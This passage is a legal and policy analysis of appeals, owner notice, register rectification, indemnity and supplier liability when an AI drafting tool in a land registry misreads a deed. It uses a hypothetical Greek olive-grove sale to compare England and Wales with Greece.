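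Maria's position as a refused applicant is weaker. If nobody has objected, the registrar has no dispute to refer to the tribunal, and the 2002 Act gives her no general right to appeal the refusal there. She can ask HM Land Registry to reconsider, or apply again with better evidence, though the new application will have a later filing time. Otherwise she needs judicial review, in which a High Court judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. She must file promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose, and she needs the court's permission to proceed.

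| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | What the judge or tribunal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece: cadastral judge | An applicant whose deed the office refused | Set under Law 2664/1998; check the current text | Overturn the refusal |
| England and Wales: objection and First-tier Tribunal | Almost anyone, while an application is pending | The date in the notice, or completion of the application if there was no notice | Have the application completed or cancelled |
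| England and Wales: judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest, including a refused applicant | Promptly, and within three months at most | Quash the decision, usually returning it to the registrar |

Judicial review is a poor remedy for a misread document. The judge normally asks whether the registrar's conclusion was lawful, not whether it was right. Even if Maria wins, the case usually goes back to HM Land Registry, which could run the same file through the same software and get the same draft. Greece gives a refused applicant a more direct route than judicial review, and England gives a better one to an owner who learns of an application before the registry completes it.

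### Telling the owner before the entry

None of this helps Anna if she does not know about the application. If the registry accepts it, she has no refusal to appeal. Article 20 of Law 5142/2024 refers to challenges against decisions to accept or reject a deed, but by the time Anna hears of an acceptance, she probably needs to change an existing entry. Notifying her before the entry is made would give her a chance to object, as an appeal does for Maria.

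Greek law already has a detailed notice procedure for correcting boundaries on the map. If a correction affects neighbours who have not already agreed to it, the applicant must have them notified within 20 days or the application is inadmissible. The notice goes to the neighbour's government mailbox, with an alert by email or mobile phone. If the neighbour has not registered an email address or does not log in, a bailiff delivers it. A neighbour who could lose 40 square metres gets a personal warning and 30 days to object, but Law 5142/2024 creates no comparable warning for Anna, who could lose the whole plot.

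A registry could adapt this procedure for deeds. When Petros's deed arrived, the registry would write to Anna at the address it already held, as well as any supplied with the application. If someone had recently changed her address, it would also write to the old one. It would then wait, perhaps ten working days, before making the entry.

Every honest buyer would have to wait because of a few bad sales. The registry can limit this harm by waiting only in risky cases, such as sales by agents, and sending the notice without a delay in the rest. It can also protect Maria's priority during the ten days by making a provisional entry first, as the office does in Greek mapping cases. When that entry becomes final, it takes effect from the earlier date. Her bank might still not release the loan until the ten days were over.

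The registry should not copy the Greek rule that treats a neighbour's silence for 30 days as consent. That rule may be reasonable for a small boundary correction, but Anna's silence might only mean that she was in hospital or no longer used the address. Her silence would not give Petros authority to sell, so the head would still have to read the power of attorney and refuse the entry if the document covered only the grove.

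Alert services are a cheaper but weaker form of protection. HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails users when someone applies to change the register for a property they monitor. Solicitors Journal reports more than 900,000 live accounts. If each account monitored a different title, the service would cover about one in thirty of the more than 26 million titles on the register. Coverage could be higher, because an account can monitor up to ten properties. But owners have to sign up, and those who have never thought about fraud are the least likely to do so.

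An alert does not stop the entry either. Anna would have to read the email, understand it and object before the registry completed the application, and faster registration leaves her less time. In England, an owner can also ask for a restriction, an entry that prevents a sale from being registered unless a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the owner. A restriction is stronger than an alert because it works even if she never opens the email.

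Notice works only if the register lists someone to notify. Protothema reports that 3.4 million Greek properties still appear under "unknown owner". When a mapping correction affects one of these properties, the notice goes to the Greek State, which may not know who the real owner is. Registries will still need a way to correct wrong entries afterwards.

### Who should hear the appeal, and from what

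A registry can offer an internal review before anyone goes to court. This would be quicker and cheaper for Maria, provided the review doesn't use up her time to file in court. The law or the registry's rules should pause the court deadline during the review. If neither can, the registry should warn her in the refusal to file in court as well.

The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the decision. The second body in Greek mapping appeals is a useful model, because the law excludes the engineer who made the first decision and any salaried lawyer who advised on it. Random selection also stops either side from choosing a friendly reviewer. The voting rule is less attractive, because the body has two members and an appeal fails unless both accept it. A third member would give the applicant a fairer chance but would take more staff time.

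The reviewer should read the deed and Maria's objection first and look at the draft only after forming a view, as the second reader of a risky deed does. The registry should not let the same software draft the answer to the appeal, because it would probably misread the power of attorney in the same way. The reviewer can use the draft and the logs afterwards to find out how the mistake happened.

A reviewer who finds the refusal wrong should be able to replace it with an approval. Sending the case back to the original official would delay Maria further and might produce the same result. The new decision should also keep her original filing time where the law allows this, since otherwise she could win the appeal but still lose the land to someone who applied in the meantime.

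The reviewer should then report the cause to the people who run the software. If the software failed because the power of attorney described the land in words, the registry may have refused other valid deeds for the same reason. Those applicants may have given up, or paid for a new power of attorney they did not need. A court usually decides only the case before it, so the registry's rules should require a search for similar cases after every successful appeal of an AI-drafted decision. The search should include approvals, because software that cannot match a description to a parcel may also miss a mismatch.

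### Appeals in a registry with a backlog

At its early 2026 pace, Greece's Cadastre would need about six weeks to process the roughly 120,000 registrable deeds now waiting. That is an average, and the hardest deeds may wait far longer. The backlog may also grow, because the Cadastre expects its working system to expand from about 80% of the country at the end of September to 99% by the end of December.

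Greece also has a backlog of 102,073 cases from the survey that created the cadastre, including corrections to first entries, and another of about 200,000 objections to the forest maps, according to Protothema. The combined total of more than 420,000 is not a count of appeals over deeds, because most of the 120,000 applicants have no decision to challenge yet and the other cases do not concern refused deeds. None of the three figures shows how many people are waiting for a cadastral judge to review a refusal. The Cadastre and the courts should publish that number, along with how long the appeals take and how many succeed.

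An applicant whose deed is stuck in the queue may be as badly off as one who has been refused, since neither can use the land as security. A right to appeal against refusals does not help an applicant who is still waiting. The law could allow the applicant to go to the judge after a fixed period without a decision. That would not create more officials, however, and a short period might encourage a busy office to issue quick refusals to meet the deadline.

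AI drafting could also move delay from the registry to the courts. If the Greek tool saves 15 to 20 minutes on an average contract, one wrong refusal that takes the judge, lawyers and registry staff ten hours in total cancels the time saved on 30 to 40 contracts. Most of those hours would not appear in the registry's own figures.

Internal review takes little staff time by comparison. Suppose a registry decides 650,000 deeds a year, about as many as the Greek Cadastre completed in 2025. If it refused 3% of them and one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, it would have 1,950 reviews a year. At two hours each, these would take 3,900 hours, roughly the working time of two or three people. A small team could handle even five times as many.

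Reviewers should take urgent cases first, such as a buyer whose loan offer is about to expire, and group appeals that raise the same question. If forty applicants challenge refusals based on powers of attorney that describe land in words, reviewers can settle the legal question once and then look at the facts of each deed. While an appeal is pending, the registry should note it on the property's page in the register, as Greek law requires in mapping cases. Anyone thinking of buying the olive grove would know that Maria still claims it.

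## Correcting the register and compensating losses

Anna finds out about the unauthorised sale only after the head of the cadastral office has signed the drafted approval and Maria has become the registered owner. Anna wants her land back, and Maria wants to keep what she paid for. The law has to decide who gets the plot, whether the other is compensated, and who pays.

### Slips, rectification and later buyers

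Clerical mistakes are the easiest to correct. If a clerk misspells Maria's surname or enters an old tax number, the registry can fix the entry without taking anything from anyone.

In England and Wales, *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 4* (2002) reserves the term "rectification" for more serious changes, which correct a mistake and also harm a registered owner's title. Any other change, such as deleting a superfluous entry, is an ordinary alteration.

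A later buyer who relied on the wrong entry in good faith may keep the land, which leaves the former owner with only a claim for money.

Before a registry corrects an entry, an official has to ask whether anyone would lose a right and, if so, give that person a hearing. The registry should not let software sort corrections by the size of the edit, because replacing one name with another may fix a spelling mistake or transfer ownership of a house.

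### Changing the register in England and Wales

Either a court or the registrar can rectify the register. But if Maria possesses the plot, for example by living in the house, Schedule 4 bars them from taking her title without her consent unless she caused or substantially contributed to the mistake by fraud or lack of proper care, or leaving the entry alone would be unjust for some other reason. If rectification is possible, they must carry it out unless exceptional circumstances justify refusing.

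Anna first has to show that the entry was a mistake, a word the Act does not define. In *Baxter v Mannion*, reported in Estates Gazette, a man applied to become the owner of a field, claiming he had occupied it for ten years. The existing owner missed the deadline for objecting, so the registry entered the man as owner, but he had not occupied the field for long enough. In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision to give the field back, so an entry can be a mistake even when the registry followed its procedure correctly.

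Courts judge whether an entry was a mistake as of the moment the registry made it, Hicks explains in The Lawyer, discussing another Court of Appeal case, *NRAM v Evans*. An entry based on a void deed, which never had legal effect, was wrong from the start, but an entry based on a voidable deed, which is valid until someone has it set aside, was right when the registry made it. Petros's deed is void against Anna because she never authorised the sale. If he had instead lied to her about the plot's value and persuaded her to sign the transfer herself, the deed would probably be voidable. A court could still set it aside and update the register, but this would not count as correcting a mistake, so the loser would have no statutory indemnity.

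Possession can decide the outcome. Estates Gazette describes an appeal about a roof space in which the owner of a new lease did not get the special protection because they had never been in possession. Maria would have the same problem if she had left the plot empty.

It also isn't enough for Anna to show that the registry was to blame. Estates Gazette's *Non-rectification of land register was not unjust* covers *Rees v 82 Portland Place* (2020), where the registry made the error but leaving it uncorrected was still not unjust.

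Anna's best argument is probably that Maria was careless. The power of attorney came with the deed, and Maria or her conveyancer could have read the words "my olive grove by the river". If the court treats the failure to notice them as Maria's lack of proper care, her possession no longer protects her.

### Indemnity without proof of fault

*Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002) requires the registrar to indemnify anyone who suffers loss because of rectification, or because of a mistake that only rectification could correct. The claimant has to show the mistake and the loss, but does not have to show that anyone at the registry was careless. HM Land Registry therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its software had misread the deed, or that the official had good reason to trust the draft.

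Under Schedule 8, a claimant gets no compensation if their own fraud caused any part of the loss, or if their own lack of proper care caused all of it. If their carelessness caused only part of the loss, the payment is reduced by a fair share. Claimants also normally need the registrar's consent before they incur legal costs.

The valuation rule can be hard on former owners. Suppose the plot was worth 120,000 euros when the registry entered Maria's name and 200,000 euros when Anna discovered the entry ten years later. If Anna gets the land back, the limit on Maria's claim is 200,000 euros, the value just before rectification. If Maria keeps the land, the limit on Anna's claim is 120,000 euros, the value when the registry made the mistake. Interest may narrow the gap, but Anna still might not be able to buy a similar plot. The delay does not defeat her claim, because the limitation period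 starts only when she knows, or should have known, that she has a claim.

In *Swift 1st*, the case of the lender with a forged mortgage, HM Land Registry cancelled the mortgage but refused to pay an indemnity, arguing that there had been no rectification. According to Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding*, the High Court awarded a full indemnity because the Act treats a person who claims in good faith under a forged deed as if the deed had been genuine. The Court of Appeal reached the same result. The law firm Walker Morris welcomed that decision, writing that such payments had been so hard to obtain that the state guarantee was "a somewhat empty promise".

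Maria cannot use the forgery rule, because Petros signed in his own name. She probably doesn't need it, since rectification would take away a title that registration had given her.

### What HM Land Registry pays

HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims in the year to March 2026, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

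| Cause | Claims paid | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | 38% |
| Errors in register entries, or omissions from them | 80 | 37% |
| Wrong extent of a registered title | 77 | 15% |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 252 | 5% |
| Errors in filed extracts | 341 | 3% |
| Other | 20 | 1% |

The five fraud claims cost an average of about £187,000 each, and the other 770 averaged about £2,000 each. The largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer of a whole property. A registry that judged its software by the number of claims would mostly be counting faulty extracts and lost papers, even though a few bad approvals accounted for much of the cost.

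The total comes to about 53 pence for each of the 4.6 million applications to change the register that year. A no-fault guarantee looks cheap at that rate partly because the total covers only losses that people discovered and successfully claimed. HM Land Registry says it does not know how many unreported errors the register contains. It has set aside £43.3 million for future payments, including £33.7 million for claims that nobody has made yet.

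Claimants often receive less than they ask for. The 775 successful claims had a maximum recorded value of £5.8 million, more than twice what the registry paid, and another 278 claims ended with no payment.

The registry also tracks errors in new entries separately. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reports that the registry reduced the frequency and impact of these errors by 2% in 2024–25, against a target of 5%. Managers can use such a measure to spot a faulty process years before the claims arrive.

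### Correction and state liability in Greece

Iason Skouzos TaxLaw's *The procedure of correction of the Initial registrations before the Cadastre Office* explains that Greek owners can ask the head of the cadastral office to correct an "obvious error" under articles 18 and 20a of Law 2664/1998. The Hellenic Cadastre's *Obvious Errors* gives the example of a right left out by oversight when data was transferred from the final survey tables. Law 5142/2024, which introduced the AI tool, also amended this procedure (text on the Hellenic Parliament website), so older guides may be out of date.

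Anna will probably have to sue unless Maria agrees to the correction, even if anyone who compares the two documents can see that they describe different land. The correction would take the plot away from Maria. According to Ta Nea, the out-of-court route works when nobody disputes the right, but a case in which someone else appears as owner goes to court. Many such cases must go through mediation first.

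Anna's lawyer should also find the right legal action. *Correction of the initial cadastral registrations* (Pliatsikas, 2018) examines the action for first entries under article 6(2) of the 1998 law. Maria's entry came later, so Anna should not rely on the deadlines for that action.

Greek law protects people who rely on the register in good faith, but this may not help Maria much. The register correctly named Anna as the owner and contained nothing about Petros's authority, so Maria relied on Petros and his document rather than on a wrong entry. Someone who later buys from Maria after seeing her name in the register has a much better claim to protection. The consolidated text of the law sets the exact conditions, such as whether the buyer must have paid.

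Anna would probably seek compensation under the general rules on state liability. Article 105 of the Introductory Law to the Greek Civil Code makes the State liable for damage from unlawful acts or omissions of its organs when they exercise public authority. Article 106 extends this to other public bodies, including the Cadastre. There is an exception if the official broke a rule that exists for the sake of the general interest. The Cadastre could argue that legality checks serve the public's interest in a reliable register. Anna could reply that a check on the seller's right to sell also protects the owner, and her argument seems stronger.

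The administrative courts hear these compensation claims, while the civil courts hear disputes over ownership, so Anna may need to go to both.

### What the claimant has to prove

In a system based on fault, Anna would have to show that somebody had been careless. The head of the office might reply that the software had been right thousands of times, and the supplier might say it had delivered the check the registry ordered. Anna could lose even if everyone agreed that the entry was wrong. Her case would depend on what the file showed, especially whether the head had opened the power of attorney.

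Under Article 105, the act must be unlawful, but the claimant doesn't have to prove that the official was at fault. Anna could rely on the power of attorney and the deed alone, without the software's logs.

Maria would still have to prove that the unlawful approval caused her loss, and this would be difficult. She paid Petros before the office approved the deed, so a correct refusal would not have saved her 120,000 euros. She could more easily claim the cost of a new roof she paid for after the registration, because she would not have repaired a house she did not own. In England she would avoid this problem, because the indemnity covers the loss of the registered title itself.

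Under a no-fault indemnity, the registry pays without asking who erred, so nobody may ever look for the cause, and the same fault can lead to another claim. The registry should therefore examine the case file after every payment, even though the claimant can be paid without this step.

### Recovering the money from the supplier

After paying an indemnity, the English registrar can recover the money from anyone who caused the loss by fraud. Schedule 8 also lets the registrar enforce any claim that the compensated person would have had against someone else. HM Land Registry recovered £112,192 in 2025–26, less than 5% of what it paid out.

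In Anna's case the registrar could pursue Petros and perhaps Maria's conveyancer. A claim against the software supplier would be harder, because English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract with each other. If Anna has no claim against the supplier, the registrar cannot take one over from her.

The registry has to rely mainly on its own contract, which needs to deal with four things besides error limits:

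- *What counts as loss.* The contract should expressly include indemnity payments, legal costs and the cost of searching for similar errors. Otherwise the supplier may argue that these losses are too remote.
- *The limit on liability.* Suppliers often limit it to the fees for one year. If a registry paid 30 cents for each of 650,000 deeds, the limit would be 195,000 euros, which would not cover two plots like Anna's.
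- *How long liability lasts.* A wrong approval may come to light ten years later, long after the contract has ended.
- *The effect of human review.* The supplier will argue that the official's signature caused the loss, not the draft.

The last point is awkward for a registry that has told the public that its officials make every decision. The contract can state that an official's review does not release the supplier from liability for a faulty draft. Suppliers will charge more to accept this term, or refuse it, and a registry may decide that it is cheaper to carry part of the risk itself. It should estimate the possible losses and make that choice before it signs.

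Even with a good contract, the registry would have to bear the loss itself in Anna's case, because the software did what the registry had ordered.

### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Member States must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Could Anna use the directive to claim directly from the supplier?

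Anna probably cannot claim compensation under the directive, because it covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to its preamble, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. The wrong entry did not physically damage Anna's house or land. She lost a legal right with a money value, which looks like purely financial loss.

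Her lawyer could argue that losing ownership altogether is worse than physical damage and so must count as damage to property. Courts may have to settle this, but the directive's definition of a defect weighs against this argument. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which the preamble distinguishes from fitness for use. A tool that misreads powers of attorney is unfit for a registry, but people would not ordinarily call it unsafe.

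The rule about data does not help either. A wrong entry might count as corrupted data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and registries, notaries and banks all use the register professionally. Anna could have a claim if the affair caused a medically recognised injury to her mental health, but that claim would cover the injury and the losses that follow from it, not the plot.

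A state that compensated Anna would face the same obstacle. Under European Union law, a person who takes over an injured person's rights can claim in their place, but the state can take over only a right that Anna has.

The directive might also make the wrong party liable. A manufacturer can be someone who has a product designed or who develops one for their own use, so a ministry that commissions software could qualify. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. They would not cover the Greek tool, which has been in use since 2024, unless a later version counted as a new product. None of this affects claims under a contract or other national rules.

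### How Anna's case ends

Suppose Anna discovers the sale after two years. Maria still owns the plot, lives in the house, and could sell for 150,000 euros.

In England and Wales, a court would probably return the plot to Anna, because Maria or her conveyancer could have read the power of attorney. Maria would then claim an indemnity of up to 150,000 euros. If the court held Maria one-third responsible for her loss, she would receive 100,000 euros from the registry, which could try to recover it from Petros. If the court found that Maria had taken proper care and that it was not unjust to leave the entry unchanged, she would keep the plot, and Anna would receive up to 120,000 euros.

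In Greece, Anna would probably also get the plot back, by agreement or through a lawsuit. Maria would have to claim the price from Petros, and perhaps from the notary who failed to compare the documents. The state might owe her only for losses that followed the wrongful registration, such as the cost of the roof.

Suppose Maria has already sold the plot to Nikos for 150,000 euros. Nikos saw her name in the register, had no reason to ask how she had acquired the land, and has moved in. In England and Wales he has a strong case for keeping the plot, because he is in possession and did nothing careless. Anna would receive up to 120,000 euros from the registry. Maria would keep the money from Nikos and make a profit of 30,000 euros on land that Anna never agreed to sell.

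Nikos is not completely safe. Estates Gazette's *Knights Construction (March) Ltd v Roberto Mac Ltd and another* reports a case in which the registry had mistakenly included part of a company's land in a neighbour's title. The neighbour sold that title, and the company still obtained rectification against the buyer. If Nikos had left the plot empty, Anna might recover it, and he would claim the indemnity instead.

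In Greece, Nikos would probably keep the plot because he paid for it and relied on the register in good faith. Anna could then claim its value from the Cadastre, because the unlawful approval made Maria's resale possible.

| Situation | Who probably has the land | Who receives money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, before resale | Anna | Maria, less a share for her carelessness | The registry, which can pursue Petros |
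| Greece, before resale | Anna | Maria | Petros, perhaps the notary, and the state for later losses only |
| England and Wales, after resale | Nikos | Anna, up to the value when the registry made the mistake | The registry, which can pursue Petros |
| Greece, after resale | Nikos | Anna | The Cadastre, or Petros if he has the money |

### One fault in thousands of entries

Faulty software can repeat a mistake in every office in the country, whereas a careless official makes mistakes only in their own cases. In the earlier example of a registry with 10,000 drafts a year, 72 wrong decisions on sales by agents passed review. If each cost 120,000 euros, one year's errors would cost 8.6 million euros. That is roughly three times what HM Land Registry paid for all its claims in 2025–26, although HM Land Registry handles hundreds of times as many applications as the registry in the example.

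Money set aside based on past claims may not cover losses from a long-running fault in AI drafting. The actuaries who estimate HM Land Registry's future payments work from historical claims and test what happens if the number of unreported claims is 10% higher or lower. A registry that adopts AI drafting should also estimate the cost of a single fault that goes undetected for a year or more.

Once the registry finds a fault, it should describe the affected files using details in the stored records, for example "all sales by agents since the March update in which the power of attorney contains no parcel code". A conventional program can then list the matching files. Suppose the registry approved 6,000 sales by agents over three years, and 1,500 of them match. At 20 minutes per file, officials could read the matching files in 500 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 6,000. They should also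 read a random sample of the other files, in case the description was too narrow.

As with appeals, the registry should not use the same language model to pick out the suspect files. A different model could help decide which files officials read first, but it should not remove any from the list.

Resales are the most urgent problem, since each one may leave a former owner unable to recover the land. Comparing every new application with the list of 1,500 parcels would be fairer than freezing them all, because most of the owners have done nothing wrong and may need to sell. If someone applied to register a sale or mortgage of a listed parcel, an official would read the old power of attorney before making the entry. The registry would restrict further dealings and write to the former and present owners only after confirming a mistake.

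The registry has to decide each case on its own facts, so it can't correct these entries in bulk. HM Land Registry received more than 540,000 bulk updates in 2025–26, such as a bank changing its address on all its mortgages, but a change of address takes nothing from a landowner. Each rectification could take away someone's home. One owner may have moved in, another may have left the land empty, and the former owner may even have approved the sale afterwards.

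The registry also has a financial reason not to search. If 72 former owners never learn what happened, it may never have to pay them. The duty to search should therefore be in the registry's rules before any fault appears, and the registry should give an outside auditor the list of suspect files, the number that officials have read and the number of owners they have told.
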